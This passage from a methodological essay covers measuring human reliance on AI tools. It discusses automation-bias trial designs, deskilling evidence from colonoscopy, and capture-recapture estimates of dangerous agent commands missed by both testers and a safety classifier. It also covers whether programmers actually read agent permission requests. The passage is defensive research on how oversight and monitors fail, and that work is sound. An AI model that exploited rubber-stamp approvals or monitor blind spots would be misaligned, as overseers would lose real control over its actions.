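| Lose in month 4 | 8 | AI | AI | AI | – | – |
| Lose in month 5 | 9 | AI | AI | AI | AI | – |
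| Always | 12 | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |

The firm would run the trial as follows.

1. Assign each programmer to a row at random, and store the schedule with her user account so that the software switches the checker on or off by itself.

2. Run the checker in the background for everyone. Its recommendation then exists even when the programmer can't see it, and the firm can tell how often she would have agreed with it anyway.

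3. Give everyone unsafe commands with known ground truth each month, and rotate the sets so that no group gets easier ones.

4. Compare the groups month by month. People who will switch later still count as "always" or "never" until they do.

In month 3, for example, 29 programmers (12 + 8 + 9) have had the checker throughout, and 37 (15 + 10 + 12) have never had it.

| Effect | Comparison in month 3 |
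|---|---|
| Global | 29 who have always had the checker, against 37 who have never had it |
| Immediate | 10 who have just received it, against the same 37 |
| Habituation | 29 who have always had it, against 10 who have just received it |
| Skilling | 7 who have just lost it, against the 37 who have never had it |

The group sizes come from a formula that keeps the combined error of the estimates as small as possible in the worst case. It minimises the sum, over all months from the second onwards, of

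2/N(always) + 3/N(never) + 2/N(new) + 1/N(lost)

where each N is the number of people with that history in that month. The numerators count how many of the four effects use each group. People who have never had the checker appear in three comparisons, so the formula puts more people in the "never" row than in any other.

If programmers stop reading the verdicts after three days, a month's data from new users will already include most of the habituation, so the immediate effect will look too small. Shorter periods would help, but a trial with T periods has 2T groups and needs at least one person in each.

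The comparisons are unbiased only under certain assumptions.

| Assumption | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Operators don't influence one another | Programmers without the checker start refusing the kinds of command it is known to flag |
| The tool stays the same | The checker gives different verdicts on the same stored commands at the end of the trial |
| Chance decides the schedule | Groups differ in experience, or managers have moved people between rows |
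| People don't react to a switch before it happens | Catch rates change in the month before people gain or lose the checker |
| The tool affects the outcome only through the operator's decision | Outcomes differ between groups even when people made the same decisions |

Influence between operators is probably the hardest to prevent, because programmers talk to each other. Someone with the checker may tell a colleague that a certain option deletes files, and the colleague then catches more unsafe commands without having the checker. This makes the immediate and global effects look smaller than they are. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites or clusters of people who are unlikely to affect each other. The firm might randomise whole teams, but ten groups would need at least ten teams. With only one team in each group, the firm couldn't separate the effect of the schedule from the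 quality of the team.

The design also needs many programmers to detect small effects. By month 5, only the 12 "always" and 15 "never" programmers contribute to the estimate of the global effect. Suppose each programmer faces 20 unsafe commands that month, and decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier examples. The four estimates would have 95% margins of error of about 13 to 16 percentage points. The firm could detect the immediate gain of 20 points and might just detect the habituation loss of 15, but it couldn't distinguish the skilling loss of 8 or the global gain of 5 from zero. Reducing the margin for the global effect to 5 points would require nearly 800 programmers.

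If the firm instead split all 100 programmers evenly between "always" and "never", the margin for the global effect would be about 7 points. That design can't separate the immediate effect from habituation, but it is the better choice for a small firm that only wants to know whether the checker helps in the long run.

### The bias from randomising each decision

Many researchers randomise decisions instead of people. For each command, the software randomly shows or hides the checker's verdict, with equal probability. This is convenient, and it lets each programmer serve as her own comparison. But she sees only about half of the verdicts, so she forms a weaker habit than she would if she saw them all.

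Wang and Baiocchi calculate how far this biases the result under a simple model of growing automation bias. The probability that an operator's decision matches the tool's recommendation is

q₀ + β_Z·Z + β_S·Z·S

where q₀ is the probability of agreement without the tool, and Z is 1 if she sees the recommendation and 0 if she doesn't. β_Z is the immediate rise in agreement, and β_S is the further rise from habituation. S measures her past exposure. It starts at 0 and approaches 1 if she always sees the recommendation, but settles around 0.5 if she sees half of them.

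Suppose the checker is right 90% of the time and both β_Z and β_S are 0.10. If programmers always have the checker, they eventually agree with it 20 percentage points more often than they would without it. Agreeing more often helps on the 90% of commands that the checker gets right and hurts on the other 10%, so accuracy rises by

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 points

In a long trial that randomises each decision, S averages only 0.5, so agreement rises by 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 points. Accuracy then rises by

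0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 15 = 12 points

The trial therefore understates the gain from full deployment by 4 points. In general, if p is the share of decisions made with assistance and μ is the share of recommendations that are right, the bias in a long trial is −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β_S. Adding more programmers doesn't reduce this bias.

The checker turns out better than the trial suggested, but agreement with wrong advice has also risen by 20 points, compared with 15 in the trial. Per 100 commands, programmers now get 18 more right because they follow good advice, and two more wrong because they follow bad advice. Habituation raises overall accuracy by 8 points but lowers it by 10 points on the commands that the checker gets wrong. Researchers should therefore estimate the four effects separately for right and wrong recommendations.

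Shorter trials underestimate the long-run gain by more because habits have less time to form. Suppose each new decision moves S a tenth of the way towards 1 if the programmer sees the recommendation, or towards 0 if she doesn't. After 28 decisions, the trial would on average measure a gain of 10.6 points. By then, programmers who had seen every recommendation would be 15.5 points more accurate than those who had seen none.

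Wang and Baiocchi also model two other ways of adapting. In alert fatigue, people agree less after seeing the tool make mistakes. In calibrated reliance, they learn to agree more when it is right and less when it is wrong. With the same checker and the same immediate rise of 0.10, and a habituation coefficient of 0.10 (−0.10 for alert fatigue), a long trial would give these results:

| How people adapt | Accuracy gain in the trial | Accuracy gain with full deployment | Rise in agreement with wrong advice, full deployment |
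|---|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias | 12 points | 16 points | 20 points |
| Calibrated reliance | 13 | 18 | 0 |
| Alert fatigue | 7.6 | 7.2 | 9 |

Growing automation bias, where people stop checking the advice, and calibrated reliance, where they become good at checking it, produce almost the same values in the accuracy columns. The difference shows in how often people agree with wrong advice. The alert fatigue model also assumes that people learn whether each recommendation was right before they make the next decision, but a doctor waiting for a biopsy result doesn't find out that soon.

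### What removing the bias costs

Randomising each decision gives a biased estimate, but it uses every decision and compares people with themselves, so chance affects the result less. Wang and Baiocchi used simulations to find how many people the stepped double wedge needs before it estimates the average global effect more accurately overall than randomising each decision. Under growing automation bias, it needed about 833 people with a habituation coefficient of 0.10, 175 with 0.20, and 3,678 with 0.05. Under alert fatigue, it needed about 5,827 even with a coefficient of −0.20.

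These thresholds depend on the simulations' settings, such as how much people differ, but most trials are far smaller than the larger thresholds. In a review of trials published between January 2023 and June 2026, Wang and Baiocchi found a median of 89 decision-makers, each making 28 decisions. With 89 people, a researcher may therefore get closer to the true global effect by randomising each decision than by running a stepped double wedge, even though randomising each decision biases the estimate. But she can't estimate the other three effects from a trial that randomises each decision without strong assumptions about how people adapt.

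The review covered 274 trials in which people made repeated decisions with the help of an algorithm. Only 51 of them (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or persisted after people lost the tool. Researchers randomised individual decisions in 52 trials, and only two used a stepped-wedge design. About three quarters of all the trials took place in a laboratory or used invented cases, conditions in which people may have little time to form habits.

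The 18.6% is approximate. Elicit, an AI research tool, searched for the papers, screened them and made a first pass at recording their features. One person then checked the papers it had included. She changed 36 classifications of how a trial handled repeated use, 22 of them from "no" to "yes", and removed 43 of the 289 papers. Her check couldn't recover relevant papers that Elicit had screened out.

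### Language models that change with the user

The stepped double wedge assumes a fixed tool that gives a single recommendation. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that large language models meet neither condition. The models write long answers that depend on what the user asks, and they may adapt to stored information about the user's preferences and goals.

This undermines the comparison that defines habituation. Suppose a firm replaces its checker with a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. By month 5, a programmer who has used it from the start may get short answers without warnings, because she once complained about the warnings. A new user still sees them. If the long-term user misses more unsafe commands, she may have become careless, or the chatbot's answers may no longer include information she needs. Her questions may also have changed. The difference between the two users still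 describes what happens after months of use, but the firm can't attribute it to a change in the people.

A researcher can partly hold the chatbot constant by keeping one version of the model throughout the trial, switching off its memory and asking it only for a verdict on each command. The result then applies to a chatbot used that way, and the firm's programmers may use it differently. If the developer replaces the model halfway through, people who joined before and after the change have habituated to different tools.

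### Evidence of deskilling from colonoscopy

In his review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling. In that study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use an AI system that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They compared only procedures that doctors performed without AI, in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

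This resembles a skilling effect, but Budzyń and colleagues compared the doctors with their earlier selves and had no group that went without AI throughout. The 6-point difference therefore includes the effect of anything else that changed over those months, such as the season or the mix of patients. The detection rate can't be converted into a miss rate because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas. If doctors tended to use AI for patients at higher risk, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas, and the rate would have fallen even if the doctors' skill hadn't changed. The confidence interval matches one that treats all 1,443 procedures as independent, so it may be too narrow.

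A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after losing AI than before having it.

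This trial also had no group that never used AI, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order. For the inexperienced doctors, the last phase came an average of 17 months after the first, so practice could have hidden a loss of skill, as Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

The two studies may not conflict. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 points, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when their unassisted work was measured, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that deskilling may fade once people lose the tool. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in country, patients and the growths they counted.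 A stepped double wedge could test the idea by comparing doctors who had never had the AI with those who had just lost it and those who had lost it months earlier.

### How an AI's mistakes affect later use

Habituation also depends on what people see the tool do. Two programmers who have used the checker equally long may trust it differently because one saw it fail. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched ten demonstrations, of which one, three or five went wrong. The number of errors and whether they fell on the simplest or the most complex diagrams were assigned at random.

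Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The software drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. This gave participants a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

Participants bid less after seeing more errors, but they may have reacted too weakly. If a participant expected to succeed as often as the demonstrations had, her chance of the reward was worth $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five. Bids fell by only $0.06, compared with this $0.20 drop in value. However, participants wrote their own instructions, so they may have expected their results to depend more on their own skill than on how the demonstrations went.

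Anthis and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between average bids after errors on easy diagrams ($0.23) and after errors on hard ones ($0.25). They had expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more, because a tool that fails at simple things seems less predictable. An exploratory analysis found a larger difference among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but only when they had seen five errors.

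The experiment measures whether people choose to use a tool, not whether they catch its errors once they do. It also lasted a single sitting, and participants saw the results of their own attempts only at the end, so it can't show how reliance develops over months. Still, it adds a reason not to tell programmers about each planted error during a long trial. They would learn to trust the checker less, so the firm would measure different habituation than if they saw only the checker's real mistakes.

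## Using two separate reports of the same event

The designs so far require a researcher to arrange the work in advance, by planting errors or deciding who gets a tool. Often a firm has only records of past work, and each record leaves something out. If two people or systems recorded the same events separately, a researcher can match their records event by event and learn things that neither record shows alone. Such records are called paired reports.

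### What to pair

Researchers can pair a programmer's account of which commands she refused with the software's log. The log is more reliable on what she clicked and when, but only she knows why. An observer sitting beside her might notice that she refused a command because a colleague warned her about it, though being watched may make her more careful. Two reviewers can separately search the same transcripts for dangerous commands that somebody approved.

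Some surveys pair what people report about themselves with what they report about their peers. This is much weaker evidence than two reports of the same event, because nobody can match "most of my colleagues approve requests unread" to a particular approval.

### How to match two reports

Suppose a firm asks two engineers to find the unsafe commands its programmers approved in March. It should first define the event, including whether a command the agent tried three times counts once or three times. Two lists that cover different things are hard to compare. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* compared 441 patients whose records showed harm from their care with 348 patients who appeared in incident reports, complaints or claims. Only 16 patients were in both groups, but this small overlap can't show how many harmed patients each source missed, because the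 reports also covered other problems that staff or patients thought important.

The engineers should then work independently. If both search only the sessions that an automatic monitor flagged, both will miss whatever the monitor missed.

The researcher needs to write a rule for matching the findings beforehand, such as the same session, the same command and times within one minute of each other. A language model can help when the descriptions vary. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in research papers and had a model judge whether each problem an AI reviewer reported was one of them. A firm that uses a model this way should check a sample of the matches by hand, because a matching mistake looks the same as a reviewer's mistake.

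When only one engineer lists a command, the other may have overlooked it or judged it safe. A third person should decide whether it was unsafe without knowing who listed it. In *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, two teams used different methods to look for harm in the records of the same 350 orthopaedic admissions. The teams then compared all 160 events they had found in total, and physicians reviewed the events their own team had missed. The firm should also keep the engineers' original lists, because lists revised after the engineers have discussed them are no longer independent.

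### Comparing two detectors

For each of 1,053 planted commands in its study of permission prompts, Anthropic recorded whether a tester caught it and whether the classifier did. It published the totals caught by the tester (143) and the classifier (937), and the numbers caught by only the tester (6) and only the classifier (800). By subtraction, both caught 137 and neither caught 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
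|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

As in the crossover example, McNemar's test uses only the disagreements, here 806 commands. If the testers and the classifier were equally good at catching dangerous commands, each would have caught about 403 of these. The test statistic is

(800 − 6)² ÷ (800 + 6) ≈ 782

and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The classifier's catch rate was 75.4 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 72.7 to 78.1).

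When the detectors disagree on only a few commands, the formula gives significant results too often. If one detector alone caught 12 commands and the other alone caught four, the statistic would be 4.0, which is just significant (p = 0.046). But the exact chance of a split at least that uneven in 16 coin tosses is 7.7%, so a small study should use the exact calculation.

The confidence interval treats the 1,053 commands as independent, so it is too narrow if Anthropic reused a few commands in many sessions. A fair comparison also needs a second table for safe commands, because this one can't show needless refusals.

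The counts also show that the testers would add little as a second check. Together, the testers and the classifier caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, whereas they would have caught about 16 at their usual rate of 13.6%.

### Checking the accuracy of one detector

Anthropic knew that every planted command was dangerous, so it could calculate both catch rates directly. A firm that doesn't know which commands are dangerous might use one detector to check the other, which can make both look better than they are.

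Suppose Anthropic had known only about the 143 commands that testers refused. The classifier blocked 137 of them, so its catch rate would have appeared to be 95.8% instead of 89.0%. Checking the testers against the classifier's 937 catches would have put their catch rate at 14.6% instead of 13.6%. The error is small for the testers but large for the classifier, whose miss rate would have appeared to be 4% instead of 11%.

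A detector's false alarms need to be checked separately from the mistakes it misses. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both in an AI system that looks for mistakes in published papers. The researchers reviewed all 316 potential mistakes that the system had flagged in 60 papers to find out how many were real, but this couldn't reveal mistakes it had overlooked. They also inserted 90 mistakes into 15 papers to find out how many it caught, though this couldn't show how often it criticised sound work.

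However, the researchers knew that the system had flagged every item they reviewed, so a persuasive but wrong warning might have convinced them. A firm could reduce this risk by mixing flagged and unflagged commands and hiding the system's verdicts from the reviewers.

### Estimating the errors that both missed

Suppose Anthropic didn't know how many dangerous commands there were, only that the testers and the classifier had caught 943 between them. Capture–recapture estimates the total from the overlap between what each caught. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

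Of the 143 commands that testers caught, the classifier also caught 95.8%. If it caught the same share of all dangerous commands, its 937 catches were 95.8% of the total, so the total is

143 × 937 ÷ 137 ≈ 978

The method therefore estimates that 35 commands (800 × 6 ÷ 137) got past both. In fact 110 did, so the estimated total is 75 too low. The 95% confidence interval for the total, about 958 to 1,025, doesn't contain the true total of 1,053 because it allows for chance but not for a wrong assumption.

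The wrong assumption is that the testers' catches and the classifier's catches were unrelated. The odds ratio measures how far they were related:

(137 × 110) ÷ (800 × 6) ≈ 3.1

The odds ratio would be 1 if the classifier's blocks and the testers' refusals were unrelated. The classifier blocked 95.8% of the commands that testers refused but only 87.9% of those they approved, so both tended to catch the same commands. Some commands were probably easier to recognise as dangerous. Session length is a less likely explanation, because the classifier's block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer. Only six commands fall in the smallest group, so the odds ratio is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 7.3).

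Calculating the odds ratio requires the number of events that both lists missed, which is what the firm wants to estimate. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) notes that two lists can't show whether they are independent. A researcher can instead try several odds ratios, multiply each by 35 to get an estimate, and see how much the estimate changes.

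| Assumed odds ratio | Commands missed by both | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 961 |
| 1 | 35 | 978 |
| 2 | 70 | 1,013 |
| 3.14 (the true value) | 110 | 1,053 |
| 5 | 175 | 1,118 |

The total changes by only about 16% across the table because the testers and the classifier had already found most of the commands. But the number missed by both, which is what matters to a firm worried about what got through, changes tenfold. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) varies the odds ratio in the same way and notes that human rights researchers often get totals that are too low because their lists overlap more than independent lists would.

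### What can bias the estimate

Capture–recapture makes five assumptions. For the two engineers searching transcripts, they could fail in these ways:

| Assumption | Failure that makes the total too low | Failure that makes it too high |
|---|---|---|
| The sources are independent | The engineers tell each other where to look | They divide the sessions between them |
| Matching is correct | The researcher links two different commands | She fails to link two records of one command |
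| There are no false reports | Both list the same safe commands, and neither has found half of the unsafe ones | One of them lists safe commands as unsafe |
| Every event is equally easy to detect | Both find obvious commands more easily | Each finds the kind that the other tends to miss |
| The set of events is closed | Some commands appear in no transcript | Each engineer covers a week that the other doesn't |

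A researcher can check the matching and the false reports by re-examining a sample. To check whether the set was closed, she can compare the dates and sessions that each engineer covered. Suppose there were 25 unsafe commands in each of four weeks. One engineer found all of those in weeks 1 to 3, and the other found all of those in weeks 2 to 4. The estimate would be 75 × 75 ÷ 50, or about 113, although there were only 100.

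Two engineers' lists can be dependent even if the engineers never speak, because some commands are easier to detect than others. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) distinguishes this from dependence caused by communication. Suppose 50 commands are obvious and 50 are subtle, and each engineer finds 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Each finds 50 in total, and on average they have 34 in common. The estimate is then 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74, instead of 100. Estimating the two kinds separately would give 50 for each, but the researcher has to know which differences between commands affect detection. Only one of the engineers needs to be equally likely to find every command, so it helps if at least one examines a random sample of commands instead of looking for suspicious ones.

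*On the estimation of population size* (2017) reports that lists in public health and demography often overlap too much, which makes the estimated totals too low. The estimate is therefore often best treated as a minimum, provided the researcher has ruled out false reports and missed matches.

*Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* applied the technique to drug-induced kidney injuries in France. It estimated that a cohort of patients contained 75% of the cases and a database of voluntary reports only 6.1%. If serious cases were more likely to appear in both, the true total was higher than estimated and both percentages are too high.

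The method gives no estimate if no event appears in both sources. In *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice*, Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues (2008) used five methods to look for harm to the patients of five doctors. They found 68 events, none by more than one method, so the formula would divide by zero. There may have been many more events that no method found, or each method may have detected a different kind of event.

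### Adding a third source

A third source can show whether the first two tend to catch the same errors. Suppose a security engineer had also searched for Anthropic's dangerous commands and found 500 of them. Of these, the testers and the classifier both caught 65, only the classifier caught 380, only the testers caught three, and neither caught 52. The odds ratio is (65 × 52) ÷ (380 × 3), or about 3.0.

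The researcher can then apply this odds ratio to the commands that the engineer missed. The classifier and the testers both caught 72 of these, the classifier alone caught 420, and the testers alone caught three. The estimated number that nobody caught is 3.0 × 420 × 3 ÷ 72, or about 52, which brings the total to about 1,047. This is much closer to the true total of 1,053 than 978 was. However, the estimate assumes that the odds ratio is the same for the commands the engineer found and those she missed, and it would be very imprecise with only three commands in the smallest groups.

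A latent-class model can be used when nobody knows which reports are correct. It treats the truth about each command as hidden and estimates every source's catch rate and false alarm rate from the pattern of agreement. With three sources there are seven unknowns: the share of commands that are dangerous and two rates for each source. The frequencies of the eight possible combinations of verdicts provide seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate them. Two sources provide only three numbers for five unknowns. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) uses a two-list model with a hidden share of dependent units, which has a similar problem and needs extra assumptions to solve it.

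The basic latent-class model also assumes that the sources make mistakes independently. If three reviewers all mistake the same disguised command for a safe one, the model counts their agreement as evidence that the command is safe. With a fourth source, the researcher has 15 numbers for estimating nine unknowns, and can at least test whether the model fits.

Even with more sources, all of them may miss the same errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the best AI model caught 71 of 100 planted errors. Versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini together caught 91, and adding two commercial reviewing systems raised this to 93. All of these systems missed the remaining seven, which the researchers knew about only because they had planted them.

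### Errors missing from hospital reports

Hospital studies provide good evidence of how many errors go unreported, because researchers have compared incident reports with errors they found themselves. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, audited the charts of 7,785 patients at two Australian children's hospitals and found 11,302 prescribing errors. Only 36 of these, or about three in a thousand, had an incident report. Observers also watched staff give 5,137 doses of medicine and recorded 2,883 errors. None of these had an incident report, including the 144 that harmed a patient.

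Most of the errors went unreported because staff did not notice them. Of 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors, staff noticed 580 (26.1%) and reported 25. A campaign to encourage reporting could have revealed at most those 580. The hospitals would have needed better ways of detecting errors to find the other 1,644.

An earlier study, *What are incident reports telling us?* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2015), found similar results at two Sydney hospitals, where staff had reported 1.2 of every thousand prescribing errors. The hospital with more incident reports had the lower error rate, so a manager who compared the two by their reports would have thought the safer one was more dangerous.

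These studies can't provide a multiplier for AI incidents. Li and colleagues found about 314 prescribing errors for every report, while Westbrook and colleagues found about 830. Because the figures differ this much for the same kind of error in one country, a firm can't assume that either applies to coding agents. It would have to audit a sample of its own sessions.

Dividing reports by hours worked doesn't solve the problem either. *Incident reporting and biosafety training in a BSL-3 select agent facility* (2014) found that trainees in a high-security laboratory reported more incidents per hour than experienced staff. The trainees may have made more errors or been more willing to report them. An independent observer could have helped distinguish these explanations.

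### Why laboratory staff don't report

Lessa, Succi and da Silva (2025), in *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals*, asked 53 workers at a Brazilian institute about their accidents and compared the answers with official records. Of the 29 accidents from 2014 to 2019 that the workers described, 13 (44.8%) weren't in the records. The workers believed they had reported 18, but the researchers found only 16, so either the workers misremembered or the researchers failed to match some reports to the records.

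Fourteen workers explained why they hadn't reported an accident. Eight thought the accident was minor, two didn't want to report it, two cited the lack of a treatment protocol, one blamed bureaucracy and one said such accidents happened often. Severity also seemed to matter in Kenya, where *Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya* found that staff were more likely to report injuries from sharp objects than other incidents.

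Safety officers gave a different account. Manheim (2021), in *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, surveyed 60 people responsible for biosafety, mostly in North America. Of the 49 who agreed that workers had reasons not to report, 29 mentioned loss of funding, 25 job loss, 25 the difficulty of reporting and 24 social pressure. One respondent guessed that staff reported far fewer than 5% of near misses but perhaps over 95% of those involving the most dangerous pathogens.

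The difference may come from who answered. Workers may find it easier to call an accident minor than to admit they feared for their jobs, while safety officers have to guess at other people's motives. The two studies also covered different countries and institutions, and both were small. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* gives some support to the officers' view. Nurses said they hadn't formally reported 373 of 747 exposures. Under-reporting was associated with low psychological safety, insecure employment and not knowing how to report, but not with recent biosafety training.

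A programmer who approves a dangerous command may not report it, either because nothing was lost and it seems too minor to mention, or because it deleted a customer's data and she fears for her job. A firm that wants reports of these mistakes should make them quick to file and promise not to punish people for them, but it should still check a sample of sessions independently.

### Reports about oneself and about peers

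Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas asked 338 University of Chicago students about their own and their peers' use of AI. In *Underreporting of AI use*, presented at a conference in 2026, they report that about 60% of students said they used AI, but students put the figure for their peers at about 90%. They attribute much of the gap to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

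The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* explains that students and their peers belong to the same population, so questions about students' own AI use and their peers' use should give about the same average. In a follow-up survey, students attributed the gap between the two averages to shame and a fear of seeming incompetent.

But the gap doesn't show how many students use AI. As The Hechinger Report points out, students may under-report their own use, overestimate their peers' use, or both. If 90% use AI, a third of users denied it. If 60% do, nobody needs to have lied, and students overestimated their peers' use. If 75% do, a fifth of users denied it and the estimate for peers was 15 points too high. The survey's two numbers aren't enough to determine the true rate, the share of users who deny it, and the error in students' guesses about their peers.

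Students might overestimate their peers' AI use because it is easier to notice someone using AI on a screen than someone not using it. The Hechinger Report compares this with alcohol and drugs, which students often think their peers consume more than they do. The follow-up survey of 98 students shows that shame is a believable explanation for the gap, but it collected opinions about the gap and didn't measure how many people had given false answers.

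The wording of the question could also produce a gap without any bias. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of students said they believed "the average student" used AI, which is different from estimating that 90% of students use it. Suppose six students in ten use AI once a week and the other four never do. If all ten know this and answer honestly, 60% will say they use AI, but all ten could say the average student does. A survey can avoid this problem by asking a question such as "How many of your last ten classmates used AI?"

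Researchers who use AI show a similar pattern. *LLMs as Research Tools* describes people who trusted themselves to use language models for limited tasks but worried that others would misuse them. The study links this to people's known tendencies to think that they are better than average and that media influence them less than others. A programmer might likewise say in good faith that she reads permission requests more carefully than her colleagues do.

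The bias may go the other way in firms that encourage AI use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggests that employees might exaggerate their AI use to please their employer, and Imas agrees that context matters. Survey questions can also make it hard to admit breaking a rule. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) describes a survey of eleven software teams in which people could answer that they knew the AI policy and followed it, but not that they knew it and didn't follow it.

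To find the true rate, researchers need to compare each person's answer with a record of what that person did. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that did this for behaviour such as voting, smoking and tax evasion. In a study of businesses in Uganda, 85% of those that had evaded tax denied it. For behaviour that people disapprove of, false denials were far more common than false confessions.

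Comparing only the totals can hide part of the error. Suppose 30 of 100 programmers say they approve requests unread, but session records show that 50 do. Perhaps 20 of the 50 denied it and everyone else answered correctly. Or perhaps 25 denied it, and five programmers who do read requests said they didn't. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by matching each programmer's answer to that programmer's session records.

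However, matching makes it harder to promise anonymity, and people who fear punishment are then more likely to lie. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend protecting anonymity as strongly as possible in such cases. They warn that more complicated methods, such as letting chance decide whether a person must answer truthfully, sometimes confuse people and don't make the results more accurate. A firm could have an outside researcher match the answers to the records and return only the totals.

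## Measuring whether people follow or bypass a safety control

A complete record of who approved what isn't enough to determine how well programmers follow a control, because they can fail to follow it in several ways. Some always work with permission requests switched off. Others read only half of the requests, or read all of them for a month and then switch them off. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when measuring whether patients take medicine as prescribed, and the researchers' terms also suit safety controls.

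### Starting, carrying out and persisting

Vrijens, De Geest and colleagues reviewed the field in *A new taxonomy for describing and defining adherence to medications* (2012) and found more than ten terms for how patients take medicine, often with different meanings. At a 2009 meeting on the subject, specialists gave inconsistent answers when asked what a "compliance level of 90%" meant. It could mean that every patient took nine doses in ten, or that nine patients in ten took every dose.

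Vrijens and colleagues therefore divided adherence into parts that researchers can measure separately. Each part has a counterpart in an approval step:

| Part | In medicine | With permission requests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting (initiation) | The patient takes the first dose | The programmer first works with requests switched on |
| Carrying out as prescribed (implementation) | Doses match the prescription, from the first to the last | She reads each request before deciding, for as long as she uses them |
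| Persisting (persistence) | The time from the first dose to the last | The time until she switches requests off for good |

Suppose 100 programmers each run 100 commands that require approval over ten weeks, and together they read 60% of the approval requests they should have read. If 60 of them read every request and 40 never switched requests on, the firm could switch requests on by default. If all 100 read six requests in ten, it could send fewer or clearer ones. If all 100 read every request for six weeks and then switched requests off, it should find out what happened in week six.

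Persistence is hard to measure because a study usually ends before everyone has stopped using the control. If 20 programmers switch requests off after an average of three weeks and the other 80 still use them in week ten, that average describes only the 20 who stopped. The share still using the control after four, eight and ten weeks is more informative. The firm should also decide beforehand how long requests must stay off before a programmer counts as having stopped, since she may switch them off for just an afternoon.

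Before measuring adherence, someone has to write down the "prescription", meaning what the control requires and which exceptions it allows. Many controls allow some. For example, a firm might let programmers tell an agent to stop asking for approval to run a code formatter. Programmers who do this are following the control as designed, so counting them as bypassing it would understate adherence.

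### Whether anyone read the request

A programmer adheres to an approval requirement formally if she presses the button and effectively if she checks what she is approving. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a 2026 paper proposing a way to document how banks' AI agents behave, notes that if people approve an agent's proposals as a formality, the agent in practice has more autonomy than the bank's policy states. The paper recommends several kinds of evidence, including how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, the quality of a sample of reviews, and whether reviewers notice planted errors.

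The time a request spends on screen can show that a programmer did not read it. If a request takes at least three seconds to read and she approves 350 out of 500 within one second, she can have read at most 150, or 30%. A long time is weak evidence that she read the request, because she may have left it open while doing something else. The firm should find the minimum reading time by testing, since people can take in a short, familiar command almost at once.

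Counting the requests on which a programmer opened the details or asked a question gives a lower limit on how many she read. If she asks why a command needs access to the customer database, she has clearly looked at the request. But she can judge many requests from the first line, so the absence of a question doesn't show that she approved without reading. Suppose she opened details or asked a question on 40 of 500 requests, and approved 350 too fast to have read them. Then she read between 8% and 30% of the requests, provided she read what she opened.

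Planted errors can help separate unread requests from misjudged ones. Let e be the share of requests that programmers read and d the chance that they recognise a dangerous command when they read it. If they approve everything they don't read, the share of planted errors that they catch is

catch rate = e × d

The firm can estimate d by asking similar programmers to examine the same commands carefully. If they recognise 80% and programmers at work catch 20%, then e is 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 25%. Most misses at work would then come from not reading, so training people to recognise danger would help little. The estimate assumes that programmers read dangerous requests as often as safe ones. If alarming commands catch their eye, they read fewer than 25% of ordinary requests. The estimate also assumes that programmers judge requests as well at work as in the test. If they judge them worse at work, they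 read more than 25%.

### What each instrument misses

| Instrument | What it misses | Usual error in measured adherence |
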